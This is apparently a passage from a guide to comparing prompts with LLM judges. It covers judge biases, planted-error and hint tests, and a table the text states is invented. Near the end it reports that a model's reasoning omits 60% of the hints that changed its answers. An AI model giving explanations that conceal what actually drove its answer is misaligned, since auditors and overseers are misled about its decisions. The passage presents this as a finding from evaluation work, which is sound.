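This correction works only if $s$ and $f$ are accurate for each prompt. Suppose 60% of texts are sound under both prompts, but one prompt's flawed texts are more polished, so the judge passes 50% of them instead of 38%. That prompt's pass rate will be about 5 points higher even though its reasoning is no better. Evaluators therefore need a sample of human ratings for each prompt.

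The known biases of model judges make this a realistic worry. According to the review in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), model judges can favour long or fluent texts, the first or last text they see, and outputs from their own model family. They also respond to signs of authority and penalise expressions of uncertainty, which people don't. Exemplars and step-by-step instructions change these features of a text. The biases differ between judges, though. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges had almost no preference for their own model family. They also found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

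Showing a judge the reasoning can also change its verdict on the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had LLM judges mark answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them when given the answers alone and 88.0% when also given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%. Its verdicts became more accurate overall, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%.

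Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. These lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 91.0% to 61.0% when placed at the start of the text, but only to 86.0% when placed at the end. The answers stayed the same, so the wording of the reasoning must have affected the judge's verdicts. The judges in these tests did not reason before giving their verdicts, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) suggests that judges that do are less affected by length and order.

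In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), ordinary plausible explanations of answers about images shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive ones.

Conversely, a judge could rate reasoning more highly because it ends in the right answer. An evaluator can test for this by having the judge score each text twice, once as written and once with every statement of the final answer removed. A large difference would mean that the reasoning score partly measures answer accuracy.

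Planting errors in answers is another useful way to test a judge. D'Souza and colleagues altered answers to make them deserve a low score on a particular criterion. For example, they added the result of an Olympic basketball final to an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean. They found that these changes fooled judges unexpectedly easily. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses pairs of answers. In one pair, the true answer says that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%, and the false one cites a 2021 paper to say that the phone dies. A judge that prefers the false answer shouldn't be used to compare prompts that differ in how authoritative they sound.

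### What to report

All figures in the table below are invented. Prompt A asks for an answer and then a short explanation, and prompt B asks for reasoning first. The accuracy figures come from the paired comparison.

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 500 questions | 70.0% | 71.6% (30 fixed, 22 new errors) |
| Range over five sets of exemplars | 67–72% | 68–73% |
| Outputs cut off | 0% | 1% |
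| Extraction errors in 100 outputs read by hand | 0 | 1 |
| Average output tokens | 40 | 320 |
| Right answers with sound reasoning (200 rated blind per prompt) | 58% | 81% |
| Planted hints acknowledged when they changed the answer | 15% | 40% |

For an automated classifier, such as one that sorts support emails, only the final answer is used. The most important measure is accuracy, or something like F2 if missing a case is worse than a false alarm. Prompt A is the better choice here, because B costs several times as much and the test doesn't show that it is more accurate.

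A tutor needs to give right answers with reasoning that a student can learn from. Prompt B is much better by this measure, though the two prompts are nearly equal in accuracy. Judging the reasoning by its similarity to a textbook explanation would be a poor substitute.

An auditor who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application needs faithful reasoning, so the evaluation should test for it by planting hints or altering the reasoning. Prompt B does better on the hint tests, but the model's reasoning still omits 60% of the hints that changed its answer, so an auditor shouldn't trust its explanations without checking them.
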